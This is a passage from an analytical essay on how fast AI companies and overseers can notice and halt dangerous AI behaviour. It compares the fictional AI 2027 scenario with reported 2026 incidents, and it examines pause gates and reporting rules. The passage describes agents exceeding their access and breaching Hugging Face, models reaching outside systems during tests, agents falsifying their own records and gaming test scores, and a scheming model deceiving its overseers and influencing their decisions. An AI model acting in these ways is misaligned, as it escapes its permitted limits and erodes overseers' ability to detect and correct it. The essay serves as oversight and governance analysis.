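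In the race ending, Agent-5 advises the people who are supposed to judge it, and it has a great deal to gain from their decisions. If its help let a committee deliberate twice as fast, the committee would only give it more autonomy sooner.

The obvious remedy is to ask a different AI, as OpenBrain does when it has Agent-3 test Agent-4. People have had longer to examine an older model, but a more capable model may be able to fool it. A rival company's model might be harder for Agent-4 to influence, but that company would benefit if OpenBrain halted. These checks also take time, about a week in the AI Futures Project's later scenario.

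The overseers don't have to trust an AI adviser when they can check its evidence themselves. If it finds two copies of Agent-4 giving contradictory accounts of the same experiment, a person can read both in a few minutes. But if it offers a new interpretability tool that seems to show Agent-5's thoughts are harmless, like the fake one in the race ending, checking the tool could take longer than the overseers have to decide.

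The overseers could require less proof to follow advice to pause than to follow advice to continue. A mistaken pause would delay research, which may be tolerable, while a mistaken decision to continue could be irreversible. A scheming adviser could exploit this rule by raising false alarms about an honest competitor, so the overseers would still need to check the adviser's evidence during the pause.

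## How quickly AI companies and governments reacted in 2026

AI companies also had emergencies in 2026. None involved catching a system like Agent-4, and AI was probably making research two or three times faster at most, compared with fifty times in AI 2027. But the companies have published when they saw and did things, sometimes to the minute, while AI 2027 gives only the month of its overseers' decisions.

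| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it began to stop things | When it told the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to the breach found on 20 July | 19 July, 5½ hours after the alert | 21 July |
| Anthropic's models enter outside systems during tests | From April | During a review that began on 23 July | Late July or August | 30 July |
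| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | 20 September | Apparently the same day | Apparently the same day | By 25 September |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, with each copy using software tools to work through a task by itself. OpenAI meant to keep the copies apart from each other and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

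OpenAI had several warnings before the breach. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found the agents using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

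On 5 July, after the agents overloaded a shared software service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The responders took the service offline the same day and had a repaired version running within hours. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

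An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network came at 12:03 on 19 July (all times are UTC) and led the company to the answer. The agents kept working, and solved one of the test's challenges three minutes before responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies compared their evidence and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

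OpenAI announced this on 21 July and halted all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models had stopped, but they later found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI's decision latency depends on which warning it is measured from. The last column of the table shows the highest constant multiplier at which a company with that latency could still halt a model in time, if the danger were four years of research away when the warning came.

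| Warning | Time until OpenAI began to stop the tests | Time until it halted the research model | Highest multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May: a team sees the message board | 54 days | 60 days | 24 |
| 27 June: first security alert | 22 days | 28 days | 52 |
| 5 July: administrator rights discovered | 14 days | 20 days | 73 |
| 19 July: the alert that led to the halt | 5½ hours | 6 days | About 240 |

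The decision window for preventing the breach closed on 11 July. Whichever warning starts the clock, OpenAI was eight days late.

After the 27 June alert, the company had two weeks to act before the breach. If responders had treated that alert like the one on 19 July, they would have begun to stop the tests within hours and halted the research model by 3 July, more than a week before the breach. They didn't because the people who knew about the problem on 27 June decided that it did not call for a meeting, not because AI research moved too fast or a meeting took too long to arrange.

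Some OpenAI employees noticed the problem in May, and others in June. But OpenAI says that as late as 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of what the agents were telling each other. Most of the delay came from slow escalation and from a judgement by on-call staff that looks wrong in hindsight.

In AI 2027, information about Agent-4 also does not easily reach senior people, partly because OpenBrain keeps secrets. The cause at OpenAI seems more ordinary. Security teams look for intruders and alignment teams look for misbehaving models, but this incident involved both. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit its usual incident categories. It now plans to list the behaviours that staff must escalate and to decide in advance who may pause a run. It also accepts that it could have responded sooner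 to some of the early signals.

### Anthropic's three months

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened during hacking tests in an outside organisation's test environment, which was supposed to have no internet connection but did.

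The earliest incident dates from April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and disclosed the incidents on 30 July. Almost all the delay came before the review, since Anthropic then took at most a week to find the incidents, decide what to do and tell the public.

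The incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer than three months if either OpenAI or Hugging Face had kept quiet, so that figure doesn't really show how fast Anthropic notices such things. According to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records, and only afterwards.

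In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A longer audit of the same kind might also have missed it.

The longest gap at Anthropic lasted eleven months and involved a missing safeguard rather than a model's behaviour. A missing safeguard doesn't set off an alert, so somebody has to check that it is there. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with this protection in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August.

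Anthropic reacted faster to problems it was already looking for. In February it saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was learning to get high scores without doing the tasks properly, so it threw away three days of training and went back to an earlier version.

In the spring, Anthropic was also creating new training exercises faster than it could check them. An automated system flagged suspicious exercises, but a person had to decide on each one, and a backlog built up. So in April Anthropic froze all changes to the exercises for about a month and rebuilt its checking process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

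The safety team in AI 2027 has the same problem, because it needs several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. Anthropic's solution was to stop adding to the backlog, but OpenBrain never does this. At 2026 speeds, a company that takes a month to clear its backlog gives up little research. At a multiplier of 50, it would give up about four years of research, and its leaders would be much less willing to do it.

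Reviewers can still make poor judgements after clearing the backlog. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms and left faulty exercises in training too long. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June.

### Pausing and restarting

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research computing clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, added that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company restarted that run on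 28 August, 39 days after it had linked its agents to the breach.

OpenAI acted on less certain evidence with Astra, its next model. On 7 August it judged that Astra might be able to find and exploit serious software flaws without human help, which would put it at the highest risk level in the company's rules. It delayed the release and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. Further tests confirmed the judgement by 1 September. Waiting for that confirmation would have delayed OpenAI's response by 25 days, equivalent to more than three years of research at a research speed multiplier of 50.

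The next incident, on 20 September, went very differently from the one in July. A research model in training gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The company said it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That means the pause began on the day of the incident, so OpenAI seems to have noticed the problem and started to stop work within about a day.

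OpenAI spent part of the pause having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before it restarted. This is a good use of AI help because people can tell at once whether an agent has escaped. If the agents find no way out, the result is harder to interpret, since an AI in Agent-4's position might not try its best.

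The public heard about the pause within five days but did not learn that it had ended until 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By then training had been running again for 22 days, so anyone outside the company who objected on hearing the news would have been too late to prevent the restart.

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests. Shelving a release protects the public from misuse, but it does not by itself end the model's use inside the company, where Agent-4 does its damage in AI 2027.

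### What governments knew

Governments mostly relied on the companies for information. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Officials in AI 2027 also depend on what OpenBrain chooses to tell them, though OpenBrain is much less forthcoming than OpenAI was.

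Britain's AI Security Institute had its own evidence because it was running the tests. It began a routine hacking test on 25 July, and on 3 August it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope. The institute took at most nine days to report this behaviour, which may have started some time after the test began. OpenAI had been about as quick in July, when eight days passed between the start of the breach and the decisive alert.

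Congress was further behind. Casar's letter refers to a post that Anthropic published on 31 August, so legislators were still asking basic questions about the April incident at least four months later. They could not have asked much sooner, because Anthropic didn't know about the incident until July. At a research speed multiplier of 50, four months would cover more than 16 years of research.

In all these cases the companies themselves decided what to stop and when to start again.

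### Noticing and convening

News of the Hugging Face breach and of Anthropic's incidents took weeks or months to reach somebody who would act, and the response then took between a few hours and a week. In this the AI companies resembled the air traffic controllers of 11 September, who were slow to understand what was happening but acted quickly once they did. The bank supervisors in the previous section, by contrast, knew about the problem for over a year and kept deliberating.

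Faster meetings would therefore have achieved little. If OpenAI had halted the research model at the moment of the 19 July alert, its latency, counted from 27 June, would have fallen from 28 days to 22, and the highest multiplier it could cope with would have risen from 52 to 66. If OpenAI had taken the June alert as seriously as the July one, that multiplier would have risen to about 240.

Automated monitoring weakens the premise that overseers' response time does not shrink as research speeds up. Computers can do much of the detection and send alerts without the delay of a person deciding whether to disturb anyone. OpenAI now has automated monitors that examine what its models are doing, and it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company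 expects them to pause the activity. At a research speed multiplier of 50, an hour is equivalent to about two days of research. Even at 2,000, it is equivalent to less than three months, still short compared with four years.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needed to react this quickly takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company in a close race would be tempted to use that computing power for research instead.

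The hour also starts only when a monitor detects something. In July, OpenAI's closest monitoring covered its internal deployments and main training runs but not all tests that involved tools, so the hour might never have started. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

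The speed of the agents matters as well as the speed of research. The agents set up their main message board on the evening of 8 July and were taking data from Hugging Face less than three days later, before dawn on 11 July. AI research was moving at roughly its usual pace that month, so a company with a research multiplier of 1 could have been caught out in the same way. No committee can work as fast as the agents, and OpenAI concluded that its safeguards have to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

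Stopping an experiment is also much easier than deciding what to do next. OpenAI needed hours to begin stopping the July tests but 39 days to restart its largest training run. METR's researchers first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August. They had over a thousand very long records to review and gave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Four weeks is quick for an investigation of this size, but at a research multiplier of 50, that time would equal almost four years of research. The danger of such a delay depends on whether research continues during it.

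OpenAI took eight days to react to the July incident and apparently less than a day to react to the September one, but two incidents at one company can't establish a trend. OpenAI was on high alert by September, and it may have been lucky in what it was monitoring. The first improvements are also usually the easiest. A company that has never required its staff to escalate strange behaviour can save weeks by starting to, but only once, while the AI research speed multiplier in AI 2027 doubles about every two months.

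The published delays probably make the companies look quicker than they are, because they cover only incidents that have been discovered. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Some of those actions may have gone unnoticed for months.

Most of the dates also come from the companies themselves. METR's researchers did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the times in OpenAI's account come from its own records, which advisers it brought in, such as the security firm CrowdStrike, helped check.

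The biggest difference from AI 2027 is the speed of research. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI was making its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If OpenAI was in a similar position, then in the 28 days from its first security alert to the halt, it made less than two months of progress, measured at the pace of research without AI. OpenBrain would have made almost four years of progress in that time.

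The agents were also poor conspirators compared with Agent-4. They were trying to get a better score, and they left tens of thousands of messages where investigators could read them. But they looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR estimates that about 7 per cent of the records it examined contained some small-scale falsification. More capable systems may be better at falsifying records. AI can speed up noticing more than any other stage, and a scheming AI also has the most to gain from interfering there.

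### Reporting deadlines and regular reviews

Laws and voluntary codes give companies fixed periods in which to tell the authorities about an incident.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
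| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

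Within SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline, a company could do research that would normally take five months if AI made its research 10 times faster, or just over two years if AI made it 50 times faster. At OpenBrain's speed in September 2027, a company could discover that a model was deceiving it, use that model to build a successor and still report the discovery on time.

Under all three sets of rules, the reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so none of them would have shortened Anthropic's three months. A company that monitors less also discovers fewer incidents to report. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach two days after the decisive alert. Only two of the deadlines are that short: California's 24 hours for an imminent danger to life and the EU's two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

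The deadlines might have mattered more after 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own network. The takeover probably would not have counted as a reportable incident. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. If it had counted and all three rules had applied, the 72-hour limit would have expired on 8 July and the EU's five-day limit on 10 July, the day before the breach. California's 15-day limit would have expired on 20 July, when OpenAI was already talking to Hugging Face. Small differences between deadlines can affect whether a regulator hears of a problem before or after it spreads, but the regulator would still need time to understand the report and the power to act on it.

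SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI, normally every three months, whether or not anyone has discovered an incident. In AI 2027, Britain's AI Security Institute has no such information about the systems that OpenBrain keeps in-house.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report published on 14 August covers the period up to 15 July, so it was already a month out of date. Anthropic began the review that uncovered its test incidents eight days after that period ended. At a multiplier of 50, the report would have been four years of research behind when it was published, and readers would have waited another 12 to 25 years of research time for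 the next one. Reports like this can explain how a company thinks about risk, but they come too late to serve as warnings.

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. It relies on internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. OpenAI already had such a committee in July. Its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the Hugging Face breach, as OpenAI (2026) announced on the day it disclosed the incident. But in June, whoever was on call made the decision, in practice, not to stop the tests.

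At a multiplier of 50, a board committee that meets every three months would miss more than 12 years of research between meetings, so it could not supervise the research directly. It could make sure that on-call staff know what to escalate and have the authority to stop a test at night. An auditor could raise a false alarm without warning and time how long it takes to reach somebody who can act on it. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, an alarm would have taken more than three weeks to reach such a person.

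## Rules that stop research while people decide

The argument that oversight must fail depends on research continuing while the overseers deliberate. But a company controls its own computers and can decide in advance what they do during that time. It can let research continue until somebody orders a halt (default-continue). Or it can make research halt at once, as trading in one futures contract did in the flash crash, and stay halted until somebody approves a restart (default-stop).

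### What a default-stop saves

Suppose the Oversight Committee takes 14 days to decide about Agent-4 at a research speed multiplier of 50. If research continues by default, OpenBrain does 700 days' worth of research in that time, or nearly two years' worth. If research stops by default, OpenBrain does none, and the committee votes on the same system it started discussing. At a multiplier of 2, the choice of default affects only four weeks' worth of research.

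A default-stop halts research while the overseers convene and deliberate, but they still have to notice the problem, escalate it and carry out the halt. In the earlier example, noticing and escalating took 15 days of the 30-day decision and enforcing took 2, so only those 17 days count against the decision window. If the danger is four years of research away, the committee can act in time at a constant multiplier of up to about 85, instead of 48, however long it deliberates. If monitoring also cuts the 15 days to one, the limit rises to over 480.

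When a default-stop halts research while the committee decides, OpenBrain loses the progress it would have made. Its executives would see a two-week stop as a loss of nearly two years of progress. Faster research therefore makes a default-stop more useful but harder to accept, even without considering what a rival might do in the meantime.

### How a gate works

A gate is a default-stop rule for a particular step, such as a training run or an internal deployment. Nobody may start the step, or resume it after an alarm, without approval. The company must decide in advance what triggers the gate, who can stop the work, exactly which work must stop, and what evidence is needed to resume.

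OpenAI proposed gates of this kind on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the document would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because it doesn't yet know how to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

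Bu (卜) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the proposal. One staff member writes the safety case, and another looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent. The training team must answer the dissent. The case then goes to a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these steps into practice when it published them.

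The table sets the proposal beside a gate that OpenBrain could have used in September 2027.

| | OpenAI's proposal | A possible gate for Agent-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A run is due to start or continue; nobody answers a priority alert in time; someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case | Noise tests suggest that Agent-4 is underperforming on purpose |
| Who can stop the work | Any of the three senior reviewers; software, if nobody answers the alert | Anyone on the safety team |
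| What halts | The affected runs | Agent-4's work on Agent-5, and its shared memory |
| What reopens it | Presumably a repaired safety case that all three reviewers accept | Isolated copies of Agent-4 give consistent accounts of their research |

The exact trigger for a pause matters a lot. OpenAI's software would pause a run if nobody answered an alert, but that rule would not have helped on 27 June 2026, because the on-call staff answered the alert and let the test go on.

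OpenAI's half-hour rule is stricter because staff must pause unless they can show that the alert is false. The agents' message board in June was real, so an alert about it would not have been false. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the rule covers all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it applies only to likely violations of critical security boundaries, so someone still has to recognise the message board as a likely violation.

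The company also has to choose carefully which activities to halt. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 25 per cent of its computing power for experiments and 6 per cent to run copies of Agent-3, and it could switch off either without the other. If OpenBrain stopped Agent-4's experiments for 14 days in September but left Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity, research would nearly stop, while Agent-4 would keep thinking at 50 times human speed. Each copy would have the equivalent of almost two years of human thinking time to work out how to influence the decision.

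### Where to put a gate when training never ends

Gates are easiest to place when a company finishes a model, tests it and then releases it. OpenBrain follows this sequence less and less. The AI Futures Project calls "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer even for Agent-1, and from January 2027 OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, using data that the previous day's version produced. A gate at public release would not help either, since OpenBrain uses Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 internally without releasing them.

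Real companies' rules have had similar gaps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only in some cases where a model might evade oversight. The September proposal covers reinforcement learning but not external or internal deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

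OpenAI closed part of the gap in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before release to customers. But the research stage includes using models in sealed-off environments as well as training them. If a system like Agent-4 could do AI research in those environments, the company might get much of what it wanted from the system before the first review.

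A company that trains continuously could place its gates by the amount of research done. Suppose that OpenBrain has to stop for a 14-day review after every six months of research time:

| Multiplier between reviews | Days of work between reviews | Average speed, including reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 61 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 18 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 250 | 0.7 | 12 |

The average multiplier can't exceed 13 (six months divided by 14 days), however fast the AI becomes, so the gate also limits the speed of research. It would be very unpopular inside the company, because at a multiplier of 50 research would be paused four days out of five. It would also need an agreed way to measure research time, perhaps through the computing power used in training or scores on a fixed set of tests.

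Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a required wait at a different point, before a new model starts to help build its successor. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones, and that an expert agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out its own 14-day wait.

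With a 60-day wait from early September, Agent-4 could not have started work on Agent-5 until November, the month in which OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 in AI 2027's race ending. But such a wait only partly stops research, because older models can continue it. If OpenBrain had followed Anthropic's 14-day rule and gone back to its August research speed multiplier of 25, it would still have done almost a year of research in those 14 days.

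Anthropic's rule also exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides what counts as that work and what counts as capabilities research. The distinction would be awkward in AI 2027, where Agent-4 needs interpretability research to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4's goals, and OpenBrain would call that research safety work.

Daily updates also make it unclear which version counts as a new model. One answer would be to allow only versions at least 14 days old to be used for AI research, so that people had two weeks to examine each version first. They would still have a new version to examine every day.

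### Thresholds stated as research speed

Two companies have set thresholds for the speed of AI research. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its rules for the most serious risks, has a "Critical" level for self-improvement. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the calendar time this took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example) and keeping up that pace for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

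OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules by August.

Anthropic's test is whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If both companies mean overall progress, and half of that normally comes from algorithms, as AI 2027 assumes, a doubling requires a multiplier of 3 on algorithmic progress, and a fivefold speed-up requires 9. OpenBrain reaches 3 in January 2027 and 9 shortly before June, so it would have met Anthropic's test about five months before the fivefold one.

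OpenBrain would reach OpenAI's threshold even later because the speed must be sustained. If "several months" means three, OpenBrain would meet the condition in September, after doing roughly another four to six years' worth of research since June. It would meet the alternative condition, a superhuman researcher, only a month sooner. Waiting for a sustained speed-up prevents a halt over one unusually fast month, but research continues while the company measures the speed.

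Speed is also hard to measure precisely enough to settle an argument. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which is right at Anthropic's threshold, but the estimate's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides. The AI Futures Project's figure for AI's own contribution, 1.7, is below the threshold. A manager who wanted to continue could cite the lower figures, while a worried researcher could cite the 3.

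A company can reduce this problem by choosing in advance which figure counts. If it uses the top of the range, research will sometimes stop when nothing is wrong, but people won't have to agree on the true value first. Events such as an agent reaching the internet make clearer triggers than any estimate of speed. Commenting on OpenAI's proposal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz goes further and wants an attempt to count as an incident even when safeguards stop it or the model gives up. He would also count intent, which would give an earlier warning but bring back much of the vagueness.

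### False alarms

Critics can reasonably object that automatic halts would stop a lot of harmless work. The imaginary test from the earlier example flags 90 per cent of scheming systems and 30 per cent of honest ones. If OpenBrain ran it every month on an honest system and stopped for 14 days after each alarm, it would lose about 50 days a year.

It could instead stop for one day after an alarm and run a second, independent test. If it stopped for the full 14 days only when the second test also raised an alarm, it would lose about 19 days a year. The chance of missing a scheming system in any one month would rise from 10 to 19 per cent, because both tests would have to detect it. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage the system could do before the next month's test.

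OpenAI's half-hour rule similarly puts a quick check before a longer halt. Its weak point is that someone with 30 minutes to decide, and colleagues waiting for their run, may find it easy to believe the alarm is false. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags even though they had no such deadline.

### Pressure to reopen early

Once research is paused, everyone whose work is waiting has a reason to want it resumed. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had gained administrator rights over a shared service. Managers had also passed up earlier chances to look more closely. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that top executives ignored emails from two employees who worried, months before the breach, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly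 during tests.

Deciding beforehand what evidence will reopen the gate makes it harder to lower the standard under pressure. It also changes who has to prove their case. In AI 2027, critics have to show that Agent-3 is dangerous, and OpenBrain continues its work when tests are inconclusive. With a gate, the same test results would keep the system switched off.

Much then depends on who judges the evidence. According to Bu, OpenAI plans to hold the senior leader in charge of a run responsible for its safety case, and to count this in performance reviews. But the three people with a veto are all senior managers at the company. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff.

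Outside evaluators could also check the evidence. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Apollo's team of six is to spend four months inside OpenAI. Among other things, it will examine whether training has rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if models tried to do so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised.

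At a multiplier of 50, four months of research equals more than 16 years at the normal pace, so no company would willingly pause research for that long. To give a useful answer within two weeks, evaluators would need to be inside the company already and know its systems well.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests, despite the commercial value of a new release. The model overstepped its tasks and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. But Altman described the decision as normal business, since users would not have liked the model. The decision is therefore a weak test of whether a company would resist pressure to reopen a gate for a system that works as well as Agent-4.

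The evidence may also come from AI. Casper and Mindermann (2026) warn in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to verify the results. In the slowdown ending, AIs write most of the case for Safer-4's safety, and the humans run out of time to check it. A gate gives them more time, but they still need some evidence the system under review could not have faked.

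### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

A company can remove limits it sets for itself. Early safety policies often included a promise to stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three companies' policies that called for a halt if their safeguards were not good enough. One was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which from 2023 committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do.

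Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on publishing regular Risk Reports and plans for improving safety.

Anthropic argued that a careful developer that paused alone would let less careful ones set the pace, and would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said its old thresholds had been hard to apply, because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one.

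Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *TIME* that he understood the change but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. Tech Trenches is harsher about Anthropic's later offer, made in June, to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

Anthropic's point about competitors deserves a serious answer, and it applies to any halt by one company. Its point about unclear tests is less convincing. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company can either stop or carry on until it knows. The difficulty of testing doesn't favour carrying on, and it would have been a good reason to write better triggers.

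Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the pledge. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He presented the delay as an experiment and said that no incident had prompted it. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original date and can't check the new one. But it accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of over a month in a filing where a false statement carries legal risk.

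Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Only Anthropic can judge whether that condition is met, and Amodei doesn't say in the passage what evidence would lead it to that belief.

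Amodei himself says that self-regulation is not enough, according to Diario TI. Under his proposed law, regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, and a company could not cancel the rule by publishing a new version of its policy. Slow legislatures would help, because a Congress that takes months to pass a law usually takes months to repeal one. A law passed while the multiplier was 2 might well still be in force when it reached 50. But regulators would have to be willing to use it, and in AI 2027 the President takes OpenBrain's side.

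## What waiting costs when a rival keeps going

One reason the President sides with OpenBrain in AI 2027 is that American regulators could stop OpenBrain, but its Chinese rival DeepCent would carry on. Opponents of shelving Agent-4 similarly argue that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause by one side could give China the lead and, with it, "control over the future".

### The price of two weeks

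How much OpenBrain loses by pausing depends on what DeepCent does in the meantime. In the simplest case, DeepCent follows the same path at the same speed, 60 days behind. If OpenBrain halts research for 14 days, its lead falls from 60 days to 46, whatever the multiplier. A higher multiplier means those 14 days represent more capability. At a multiplier of 50, they amount to almost two years' worth of research.

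DeepCent would do about one year of research during a two-week halt, rather than the two years OpenBrain's executives might expect, because its research is slower. If the research multiplier doubles every two months, DeepCent's is 25 when OpenBrain's is 50. OpenBrain's lead would shrink from six years of research to five. Four such halts would use up 56 days of its 60-day lead.

In the scenario's August figures, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. This is consistent with the assumption of equal speed if DeepCent also reaches 25 two months later. The AI Futures Project expects the gap to grow. DeepCent has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power to OpenBrain's 20, and the US has just tightened its export controls. China has also lost its last spy in OpenBrain.

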